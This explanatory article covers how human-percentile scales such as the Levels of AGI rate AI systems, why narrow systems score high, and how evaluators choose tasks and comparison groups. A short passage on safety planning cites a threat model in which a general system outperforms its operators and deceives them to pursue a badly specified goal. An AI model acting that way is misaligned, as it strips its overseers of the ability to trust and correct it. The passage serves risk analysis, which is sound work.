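# Why narrow AI systems score high on human-percentile capability scales, and how evaluators correct for it

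## How percentile scales work and where narrow systems land on them

A human-percentile capability scale rates an AI system by the share of people it outperforms at a task or range of tasks. Researchers use such scales to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. One often-cited scale, Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, has five performance labels: Emerging, Competent, Expert, Exceptional and Superhuman. A chess program can earn the Superhuman label, and so could a system that beat every living person at nearly every kind of mental work. Because such different systems can get the same label, evaluators have trouble assigning ratings, and other people have trouble judging how much those ratings are worth. The problem comes partly from the statistics and partly from the layout of the framework's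 table.

### Percentiles and z-scores

A percentile rank is the percentage of people in a named group, called the reference population, who score below the system. If 1,000 people sit a test and 900 of them score lower than the system, the system is at the 90th percentile of that group. The rank can't be interpreted without knowing the reference population, because the same system can rank differently in different groups. Suppose one adult in ten can program, and a coding system does better than half of those who can. It is at the 50th percentile of programmers. It also does better than the nine adults in ten who can't program, so it is at the 95th percentile of all adults (90 plus half of 10).

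A percentile is a norm-referenced score, which means it shows a test-taker's position relative to other people. A criterion-referenced score shows what the test-taker can do, regardless of how others perform. For example, a driving examiner passes everyone who can park, reverse and stop safely. AI benchmarks mostly produce criterion-referenced scores, such as the share of problems a model solves, and converting one to a percentile requires knowing how people score on the same problems. The two are easy to confuse because both can be written as percentages. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) has an "AGI Score" on which 100% stands for the abilities of a well-educated adult. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5's score is a total across ten equally weighted abilities, and it doesn't mean that the model outperformed 57% of people.

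Percentiles are also poor at showing distance. For that, statisticians use the z-score, which is the distance from the human average in human standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread):

z = (system's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Many human test scores roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, on which the 50th percentile is a z-score of 0, the 90th is 1.28, the 99th is 2.33 and the 99.9th is 3.09. The 0.9-point rise from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile therefore takes 0.76 standard deviations, more than half of what the 40-point rise from the 50th to the 90th takes. Once a system outscores the best person in the group, its percentile stays at 100 however much it improves.

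*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, with human test-takers. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a 15-problem contest for strong high-school students, the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5. The model scored 13.20, which gives a z-score of (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, or roughly the top 3% of entrants. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02, or around the bottom 16%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both tests, with z-scores of 2.29 on the mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles.

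The authors offer these figures only to illustrate the method, and they need careful interpretation. The two z-scores are measured against different groups, since the mathematics entrants are a selected group whom the authors treat as experts, while the puzzle-solvers represent people in general. The percentages also assume a normal curve. A perfect paper in the mathematics contest would have a z-score of 2.50, and a normal curve puts about six entrants in a thousand above that, even though no one can score higher than a perfect paper.

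### The Levels of AGI table

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper with the same lead author, set out the Levels of AGI as a table with two axes. The framework dates from 2023 and the current version of the paper from September 2025. Performance is the depth of a system's abilities: how it compares with people at a given task. Generality is breadth, the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance. The authors divide generality into just two columns. A narrow system performs one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, among them metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. These are the levels, with most of the examples that Morris and colleagues give:

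| Level | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software, compilers | human-in-the-loop computing, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; language models at short essays and simple coding | not yet achieved |
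| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Imagen, DALL-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

In 2023, the narrow column already had systems at every level, while the general column had none above Emerging. Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker, was at Expert. Exceptional included Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Superhuman included Stockfish, a chess engine anyone can download, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence.

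Above Emerging, the percentiles count only people who have the skill, the "skilled adults" in the table. In the paper's example, English writing ability is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This rule makes the thresholds much harder to reach. The coding system that beat 95% of all adults would be barely Competent. Someone must also decide who has the skill, and the argument over AlphaFold's and DALL-E 2's ratings begins with that decision.

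A general rating sets a minimum for most tasks. A Competent AGI must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and it may be Expert or even Superhuman on some of them. In the 2026 paper on jaggedness (the unevenness of a model's abilities), Morris and colleagues describe the AGI level as a floor with spikes rising above it. This is why the chatbots of 2023 appear in the table twice. They wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, so they are listed in the narrow column for those tasks. They were still Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI.

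Morris and colleagues call all of these entries approximate and propose no benchmark that could settle a disputed one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores definitions of AGI on how well they could decide a dispute, marks the framework down because the ratings rest on Morris and colleagues' own assessments, with no outside check or appeal, and because their company, Google DeepMind, has an interest in how its systems are rated. Three of the five systems in the top two rows are Google DeepMind's. This interest probably has little effect on the narrow ratings, since AlphaGo's skill at Go, for example, is hard to dispute. It could have more effect on the general ratings, where the set of tasks is still open.

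### Where frontier models stand in late 2026

The placements are out of date. The 2025 revision renamed Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional" but did not change the ratings of the 2023 chatbots. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the updated paper rates AI as "emerging" and not yet "competent". At least one of the original reasons for that rating no longer applies. Mathematics was among the weak subjects in 2023, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems (cited in AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

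Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI after Astra's release that "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind and co-wrote the Levels of AGI, told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg is also a director of the DeepMind Institute, whose launch essay says that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks and that the gaps should close soon.

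None of these statements includes a level from the table, and Legg's would be hard to convert into one. Under the definition in the institute's essay, as Constantin reports it, a system is AGI only if it has the full range of human mental abilities. Competent AGI requires only performance at the middle of the skilled range on most tasks, so a model might not meet the essay's definition and still be Competent or better.

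An evaluator also can't read a capability level off Astra's test results. Most of them are criterion-referenced, like the FrontierMath score or the 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and don't show how Astra compares with skilled adults on the same tasks. One exception comes from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, which found that Astra used fewer actions than its median human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive environments that the player has to figure out without instructions. That puts Astra above the 50th percentile for efficiency on nearly all of those levels, which is evidence about learning in unfamiliar settings. But it covers only one kind of task, and ARC Prize itself warns against taking a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI.

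Google DeepMind's newer scale doesn't yet supply a rating either. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning. The older scale compares systems with skilled adults, but the new one uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, so a 99th percentile score on one isn't equivalent to a 99th percentile score on the other. The paper's published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Anyone who needs an overall level for a model of late 2026 will have to work it out, and copying "Emerging" from the table would be a mistake.

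### The calculator at Level 0

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that "Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow." This is true of their scores, since no person can match a calculator at long multiplication. But calculator software is at Level 0 in the table, "No AI", along with compilers, which translate code into machine instructions.

The calculator is at Level 0 because of the row's name, not because of its score, since Level 0 has no percentile threshold. The name amounts to a rule that a calculator isn't AI, and Morris and colleagues neither argue for the rule nor offer a test of what counts as AI. One row up, at Emerging, they list SHRDLU, a program from around 1970 that moved blocks about in a simulated world in response to typed commands. SHRDLU also ran on rules that its programmer had written by hand, and nobody would have called it better at its job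 than a calculator is at arithmetic.

The rule keeps calculators out of the narrow column, which removes the most instructive example. If a calculator counted as AI, it would be rated Superhuman Narrow AI, level with AlphaFold, and most readers would see at once how little they can infer from "Superhuman" about what else a machine can do.

### How the column gets lost

Both columns use the same level names. AlphaGo's full label is "Exceptional Narrow AI", while a system that reached the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks would be "Exceptional AGI". Shortening either label to "Exceptional" removes the only part that shows whether the system is narrow or general.

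Even careful writers can confuse the performance and generality axes. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives AlphaGo's full rating, under the older name, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", but it introduces the thresholds from Competent to Superhuman as "higher levels of generality". A reader who looked up AlphaGo's 99th percentile in that list alone would conclude that AlphaGo is a highly general system.

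The error can also go the other way. The framework rated language models Emerging AGI overall and Competent Narrow for essays and simple code. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports instead that it placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of AGI. This treats a rating for a few tasks as a rating of the whole system, which makes the models look better at their tasks and less general than the framework rated them.

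People can make the same kind of error without a table. Morris and colleagues warn in the jaggedness paper that users may judge a model's weakest abilities by its strongest ones, and so trust it with work it does badly. They present this as a likely hazard and did not test it experimentally.

### "Exceptional AGI" in safety planning

Leaving out whether a system is narrow or general matters most at Level 4, because safety researchers plan around that level. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to technical AGI safety prepares for "Exceptional AGI", a term the Levels of AGI paper now also uses. Morris and colleagues expect many concerns about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) to emerge at Exceptional AGI and at superintelligence. Their example is a system that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks and deceives them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. For narrow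 systems at every level, including Superhuman, they think the risks likely stem more from how people use them.

They also distinguish narrow from general systems when discussing autonomy. Exceptional Narrow AI might let a system lead a piece of work while people guide it, as in research on protein folding. Exceptional AGI would likely make fully autonomous agents possible, with risks that include misalignment (a system's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) and concentration of power. A safety team that mistook AlphaGo's "Exceptional" rating for a rating of general ability would waste effort guarding against deception by a Go program. The opposite mistake seems more dangerous, because people used to seeing the word applied to board-game software may not react when a general system earns it.

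High narrow scores still matter. The jaggedness paper argues that a system with high peaks in the right areas could transform parts of society well before its weakest abilities reached AGI level, and Morris and colleagues single out peaks in coding and AI research as possible signs of self-improvement. An evaluator needs to know both how high a peak is and how capable the system is in other areas, but a level name alone gives only the height of the peak.

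### What the framework leaves to the evaluator

Morris and colleagues define the levels but leave most of the measuring to others. On generality, they leave open which tasks make up the set, what proportion of those tasks a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, are compulsory. They expect the required proportion to be very high, though probably below 100%. They also don't settle whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. For a self-driving car, they suggest that the informative comparison is with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since the car would replace that driver.

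An evaluator has to settle all of this before turning a percentile into a rating. The evaluator chooses the comparison group before calculating the percentile, because the percentile is a percentage of that group. The choice of tasks determines which column the rating belongs in, and the rules on tools, attempts and time determine whether the system and the people took the same test. The evaluator then combines the scores into a level, checks whether a high score holds up outside the test, and includes the column when wording the rating. Before any of these steps, though, the evaluator needs a view on what a high score on one task is evidence of, because the habit of inferring general ability from a single score comes from testing people, for whom the inference often works.

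## Deciding what one score is evidence of

Before using a high score, an evaluator should write down the claim they want it to support. Suppose a system outscores 97% of the entrants in a school mathematics contest. An evaluator could use that score to claim that the system does well on this contest, that it is good at contest mathematics, or that it has high general ability, which is what many readers take a word like "Exceptional" to mean. The two wider claims need evidence beyond the score.

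| Claim | Example | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the test | "It outscored 97% of entrants in this contest" | Scores for the system and the people under comparable conditions |
| Skill in the domain | "It is better at contest mathematics than 97% of entrants" | Also evidence that the questions represent the domain and that the system answers them by using the skill |
| General ability | "It reasons better than 97% of entrants" | Also results on many unlike tasks, or evidence that in systems of this kind a high score here goes with high scores elsewhere |

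The domain claim depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A spelling test measures spelling in a child who has never seen the list, but mostly memory in a child who learned it the night before. Both children can get a perfect score, so a teacher has to test them on new words or find out how they prepared to tell them apart.

The choice of claim can decide a dispute even when everyone accepts the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses sources from 2024 and 2025 to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It tests the claim against several families of definitions, and only the performance-based ones supported it. Definitions that require a full psychological profile or efficient learning of new skills did not, and the economic ones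 were inconclusive because they need evidence that AI is replacing workers.

### Why one score carries far in people

It is often reasonable to infer a person's general ability from one test score. Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. They measure it with correlations, which range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

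Factor analysis is a statistical method that reduces a table of such correlations to a few underlying dimensions. The largest, called the general factor or g, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's scores. The choice of tests seems to have little effect on g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cites research in which g factors from different sets of tests correlated above 0.95. It also cites evidence that g predicts job performance, educational attainment and health.

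General ability isn't the whole story, since people also have particular strengths. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, named after three psychologists, arranges abilities in three layers. The general factor is at the top, about 16 broad abilities are in the middle, and many narrow abilities are at the bottom. Ilić and Gignac describe seven broad abilities that researchers study most often:

- fluid reasoning, or solving unfamiliar problems, which psychologists often test with incomplete patterns of shapes
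- comprehension-knowledge, such as vocabulary
- short-term memory, such as repeating a string of digits
- visual processing, such as rotating a shape in the mind
- quantitative knowledge
- processing speed
- reading and writing

Two tests of the same broad ability usually correlate more strongly than two tests of different ones. (The AGI Score in *A Definition of AGI* also draws on this model.)

Correlations allow a simple prediction. If r is the correlation between tests A and B, then:

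predicted z-score on B = r × z-score on A

If scores on a vocabulary test and a spatial test correlate at r = 0.5, a person at z = 2 on vocabulary, about the 98th percentile, has a predicted z-score of 1 on the spatial test, about the 84th percentile. That prediction is an average, and if both sets of scores follow a normal curve, the spatial scores of people at that vocabulary level vary around it with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.87. About one in eight of these people will score below the human average on the spatial test, and about one in eight will score at z = 2 or above. So even with people, an evaluator who gave a 98th-percentile rating for everything based on a 98th-percentile vocabulary score would usually rate them too high.

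Psychologists disagree about why the positive manifold exists. Some regard g as a real capacity, such as the efficiency of a person's nervous system. Others think g is only a summary of the correlations between tests. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests correlate because each one draws on a sample of many small mental processes, and the samples overlap. On another theory, abilities help each other grow during childhood, as when a child who reads well picks up more knowledge. Whichever theory is right, a person's score on one test helps predict their scores on others. But these theories all concern human minds and development, and none gives a reason to expect the same correlations in a chess engine.

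### Why the prediction fails for a purpose-built machine

A correlation of 0.5 describes how scores vary within one group of people, and another group can have a different correlation. If four general AI systems score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a chess test and get the same scores on a vocabulary test, the correlation between the tests is 1. Adding a chess engine that scores 100 at chess and 0 at vocabulary, and a dictionary program that scores 0 at chess and 100 at vocabulary, changes the correlation across all six systems to −0.43.

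The human formula gives absurd results for the chess engine, which doesn't know any words. If the engine played at z = 4 compared with people, a correlation of 0.5 would predict a vocabulary score at z = 2, better than about 98% of people.

Even if a machine can take both tests, they may not measure in it what they measure in people. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups. In a simple model, a test score has three parts:

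score = a + b × ability + error

Equal test scores point to equal ability in two groups if someone of average ability would get the same score in either group, and if each extra unit of ability raises the score by the same amount in both. Repeating digits is a fair test of short-term memory in people, but an ordinary computer program can store a million digits and print them back without error, so its perfect score is not evidence of how well it could keep track of a conversation.

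Psychologists test for measurement invariance even between generations of people. Average intelligence test scores had risen over the decades, and researchers disagreed about what the rise meant. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked five tests and found that invariance didn't hold, so they couldn't attribute the gains solely to a rise in the abilities behind the scores. Checking invariance between people and machines is harder, because a researcher estimates a and b from the scores of many test-takers, and a one-off machine supplies only one set of scores.

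Coaching causes a milder form of the problem in people. Practising IQ questions will probably raise someone's score, but *Score gains on g-loaded tests* (2007) found that such gains aren't gains in g. If practice raised g, scores should rise most on the tests that reflect g most strongly, and they didn't. The problem is milder because a coached person still has whatever general ability they had before, while a purpose-built machine may have only the skill it was built for.

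A related mistake is to assume that a machine with human-level results works as a human mind does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "ascription fallacy". Its main example is Centaur, a language model further trained on more than ten million decisions people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of the mind. But when Da Pelo and colleagues described one of the tasks to other language models with no special training on it, those models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. A close match with human behaviour therefore isn't good evidence that a model reaches its answers as people do.

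An evaluator can report a machine's performance without considering how the machine works, just as they can measure an aeroplane's speed whether or not it flies like a bird. But to predict how the machine will do on tasks it hasn't tried, they need some reason to think that what produced the first score will help with those tasks.

### A short program with a near-average IQ

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines of code that scored close to the human average on IQ tests. The program searched each question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" to identify its type, then applied a rule for that type. For a number series, it checked common patterns such as adding or multiplying by a fixed amount. To complete a word, it tried every entry in a word list.

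Sanghi and Dowe gave the program 12 tests, and its average IQ was 96.27. That is about the 40th percentile on the usual IQ scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. But the scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, more than three and a half standard deviations. They had written that such a program should ideally not depend on the particular test, because it would be abnormal for someone to score over 120 on one IQ test and under 50 on another.

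The choice of tests also raised the program's average. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of the 12, and the program averaged 105.5 on those. On the other four it scored 108, 84, 60 and 59, an average of about 78. Giving each of the five sources equal weight would lower the overall average to about 83, or roughly the 13th percentile.

The program also had a lot of help. Sanghi and Dowe rewrote most of the questions by hand before entering them. When they couldn't enter a question, such as one with pictures, they gave the program the average score from guessing, which was a quarter of a point for a question with four options. Of the nine common question types they list, the program could attempt only three: number series, letter series and word completion. In a series, it could find the next item but not one missing from the middle. The published results give only a total for each test,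 so readers can't tell how much of a score came from credit for guessing rather than from solving questions.

Even the claim about test performance needs qualifying, because people taking the tests didn't have someone rewriting the questions for them. The domain claim is weaker because the scores varied so much, and the general claim has almost no support. Sanghi and Dowe expected the program to fail a test with unfamiliar kinds of question, which they thought most people would still understand. They suggested the results could mean either that the program had some intelligence or that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes little more than a list of questions with known answers.

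In 2011, after IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two *Jeopardy!* champions, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have experts write a new set of intelligence tests for a computer, though he doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the 2003 program had already taken up the challenge. But Ilić and Gignac explain that Detterman had proposed two levels. At the first, programmers could supply data and algorithms after the fact, much as IBM had prepared Watson for *Jeopardy!* At the second, the computer had to rely on what its programmers had already given it, and only success at this level would count as true intelligence. The 2003 program is closer to the first level, because its programmers studied IQ tests and then wrote rules for the questions they found. Evaluators can apply the second level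 to claims that a system is general by having someone other than its developers write the test after the system is finished.

### Small networks trained on grid puzzles

Two small neural networks from 2025 are harder to judge, because nobody wrote their rules by hand. Both did well on ARC-AGI-1, the visual puzzles on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the human average. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the benchmark as a test of "general fluid intelligence", which would make it a test of the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, one of the abilities in the CHC model.

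That paper introduced a network of the same name (HRM) with 27 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. It reportedly scored about 41% on ARC-AGI-1. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then simplified the design into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which scored 44.6% with only 7 million parameters. In the same comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8%. The TRM paper won first place in the ARC Prize paper awards (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

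TRM and Gemini 2.5 Pro score close together on a human scale. Measured against the human figures that Morris and colleagues give for these puzzles, TRM has a z-score of −0.86, or about the 19th percentile, and Gemini has −1.02. The comparison is rough because the scores may come from different sets of puzzles. But a reader who saw only the two numbers couldn't tell that Gemini could also enter a mathematics contest, while the TRM network that solved the puzzles can't read a sentence.

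#### How the networks solve the puzzles

A person taking the test studies the example pairs and then solves the new grid. HRM's developers instead trained it beforehand on examples from 960 puzzles, including the 400 on which they would score it. They kept the final test grids out of training, so the answers didn't leak. At test time, the network receives only a new grid and an ID code for the puzzle. During training it has learned which transformation goes with each code.

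ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden puzzles. This was below its public score, but far above the 10% or less that ARC Prize would have expected from a network merely overfitted to the public puzzles. HRM can't attempt a puzzle whose code wasn't in its training data, so the test had to include a new round of training, and the whole run took more than nine hours.

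ARC Prize then removed every training puzzle except the 400 used for scoring. The public score fell only from 41% to 31%, so most of HRM's performance came from training on examples from the puzzles it was scored on. HRM's brain-inspired design mattered less, since an ordinary network of the same size scored within about five percentage points of HRM.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports the same dependence in TRM, whose accuracy fell to zero when a puzzle's code was replaced with a blank or random one. TRM also chose each answer from 1,000 votes over altered copies of the puzzle, with, for example, different colours or a rotated grid. Voting added 10.75 percentage points over a single pass.

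TRM also solved hard Sudokus and mazes, but Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of problem, so no single network had all of these skills. The best design also varied by problem. The version that did best on Sudoku solved 87.4% of the puzzles but none of the mazes, while another version solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes. An evaluator who listed these results under "TRM" would be rating a method for building networks as if it were one system.

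#### What the ARC scores support

HRM's result on the hidden puzzles supports the claim about test performance fairly strongly. Whether the domain claim holds depends on what counts as the system. The trained network can't handle a new puzzle by itself, but together with its training procedure it can do so from two or three examples, which is close to what the benchmark asks of people. ARC Prize compares the training to writing a small program for each puzzle and storing it in the network's parameters. This seems a real achievement for such a small system, and more than memorisation alone.

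Neither version's results are evidence of general fluid reasoning. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that this approach trains networks from scratch on the competition's own tasks, so the developers choose the kind of problem in advance. Performance also fell sharply on the harder ARC-AGI-2. According to ARC Prize (2025), HRM scored 2% on hidden puzzles and TRM 7.8% on public ones, while the best entry in that year's competition reached 24% on a private set.

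### Do language models have a general factor?

Inferring broader ability from one test score, as we do with people, is more reasonable for general-purpose language models than for narrow systems. Their developers train them on text about nearly everything, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. If this pattern is strong enough, one score could be useful evidence about the others.

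Ilić and Gignac tested the idea with scores from March 2024. They started with 3,862 AI models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, and removed near-copies, which left 591. All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, well above the usual human figure. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results.

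The choice of tests probably made the factor look stronger. None covered spatial ability, short-term memory or processing speed, and the three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so for these models they were almost the same test. The verbal parts of the Wechsler scales, a widely used set of human IQ tests, might be a fairer comparison. They correlate with one another at about 0.55 to 0.60. Many of the AI tests were also very long, which reduces random error and so raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

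The choice of models matters too. In the main sample, Ilić and Gignac removed models of the same size whose names were very similar, but models with different names can still be variants of the same original. They expected a human-like structure, with four broad abilities under a general factor, but found only one group of related abilities under it, which combined knowledge with reading. They left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or "artificial achievement", meaning expertise from training rather than an ability to handle new problems.

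*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks instead at 39 well-known models released from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, coding and advanced science. One general dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in their scores.

Part of that figure comes from mixing old and new models. If early models are bad at everything and later ones good at everything, the benchmarks will correlate even if models of the same age have unrelated strengths. To correct for this, the study estimated how each benchmark's scores rose with release date, removed that trend, and analysed what was left. The general dimension still accounted for 77%. This is the study's best evidence that the pattern reflects more than general progress over time.

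The "fall" in the title is less certain. The general dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released over the next six months. The study attributes the drop to growing specialisation, but each group had only seven models. Its figure of 64% for later models comes from just four models on four benchmarks. A formal test didn't confirm a second dimension in any group large enough to test.

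The study also suggests that models trade one skill for another, because most correlations between benchmarks became negative after it removed the general dimension. But the negative average correlation isn't evidence of such trade-offs, because the method itself produces negative correlations. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general dimension, as these did, the scores left after its removal nearly cancel out for each model, so if one is higher, others must be lower. If the benchmarks have similar amounts of leftover variation, the average correlation will be close to −0.25 whether or not the models make trade-offs, and the study found −0.24. Which benchmarks stay positively correlated may still be informative.

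Both studies support the inference that a general language model with a high score on one benchmark will probably do well on similar benchmarks compared with other language models. Neither study shows that the same holds for HRM or a chess engine, or for tests unlike those in the sample. The models studied are also old by late 2026 standards. Once new models all score near the top of a benchmark, their scores vary too little for correlations to mean much.

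These correlations describe how models rank against other models, so they can't place a model on a human percentile scale. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* gives each model a general score from 0, for the weakest in the sample, to 100, for the strongest, and calls this score "percentile-like". GPT-4's score of 58 puts it 58% of the way from the weakest model to the strongest, which doesn't mean it outscored 58% of the models.

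Scores on two tests can correlate perfectly across models even when the models rank much higher against people on one test than on the other. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a vocabulary test and, in the same order, 10, 20 and 30 on a visual puzzle test. The correlation is 1. Now suppose people average 50 on vocabulary, with a standard deviation of 10, and 60 on the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 20. The best model is at about the 99.9th percentile for vocabulary and the 7th for the puzzles. The evaluator can find this gap only by testing people on both.

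## Choosing the people the system is ranked against

An evaluator who has decided to test people still has to choose which people, and the choice should follow from the claim. "Better than most of the public" calls for a sample of the public, while "able to do a tax adviser's work" calls for tax advisers. Evaluators mostly choose among six populations:

| Reference population | Claim it suits | Main weakness |
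|---|---|---|
| All adults | "Most people couldn't do this as well" | For a rare skill, even a weak system ranks high |
| Adults with at least an upper secondary education | "It has the broad mental abilities of an educated adult" | Weak evidence about specialised work |
| Adults with the skill | "It does this better than most people who can do it" | Someone has to decide who has the skill |
| Test-takers | "It would have beaten most of the candidates" | The group depends on who entered, and when |
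| Test-takers who passed | "It did better than most newly qualified people" | Passing the exam isn't the same as doing the job |
| Working experts | "It matches people who do this for a living" | Experts are costly to recruit, so samples are small |

The Levels of AGI framework ranks systems against adults who have the skill being tested. Burnell and colleagues chose educated adults for their newer scale. They wanted a wide sample, but they also wanted to predict how systems would perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people gain in adulthood and through schooling. The Virology Capabilities Test ranks models against expert virologists.

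Psychologists have had rules for choosing a comparison group for decades. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, three American professional associations have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966. One of these standards, which the course slides *Norms and Standardized Scores* quote, requires clearly described populations that include the people with whom test users would ordinarily want to compare their own examinees. The slides also list recency, representativeness and relevance as things to check in a comparison group, and a famous claim about GPT-4 failed on representativeness and relevance.

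### One bar exam score, four percentiles

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 scored about 298 out of 400. The case is a clear example of how much a percentile depends on the comparison group.

OpenAI gave no source for the percentile. GPT-4 took the Uniform Bar Exam, and the body that writes that exam doesn't publish percentiles for it. The figure most likely came from a chart published by Illinois, which released percentiles for its own, similar exam until 2019. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 was at the 90th percentile.

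Most law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many of the people who take it in February are there because they failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers took the exam. Repeaters also do much worse. In New York in July 2022, 75% of first-timers passed but only 23% of repeaters did, according to The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2022* (2023). A system that beats 90% of February examinees is therefore being ranked against a group in which people who have already failed are heavily over-represented.

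These are GPT-4's approximate percentiles against four groups, for the whole exam and for its two halves:

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois charts. The other two are estimates, because no chart covers those groups, but they are easy to check. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the essays to match, so the average for the whole exam should be about twice that, or 287.6. New York's pass mark is 266, and if 75% of first-timers pass, that mark is about 0.67 standard deviations below their average. One standard deviation is then (287.6 − 266) / 0.67, or about 32 points. GPT-4's z-score is (298 −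 287.6) / 32 = 0.32, which is just under the 63rd percentile and within a point of the table's figure. This assumes that scores follow a normal curve and that New York's first-timers are typical.

To get from first-timers to those who passed, the evaluator removes everyone who failed. Let p be the share of the whole group that the system beats, and c the share who failed. If the system itself scored above the pass mark, it beat everyone who failed, so:

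percentile among those who passed = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The most common pass mark is 270. On the same normal curve, about 29% of first-timers fall below it, so c is about 0.30. (According to The Bar Examiner, 30% of first-timers failed in New Jersey and 25% in New York in July 2022.) Out of 1,000 first-timers, GPT-4 beat 620, and 300 of those failed. It therefore beat 320 of the 700 who passed, or 46%.

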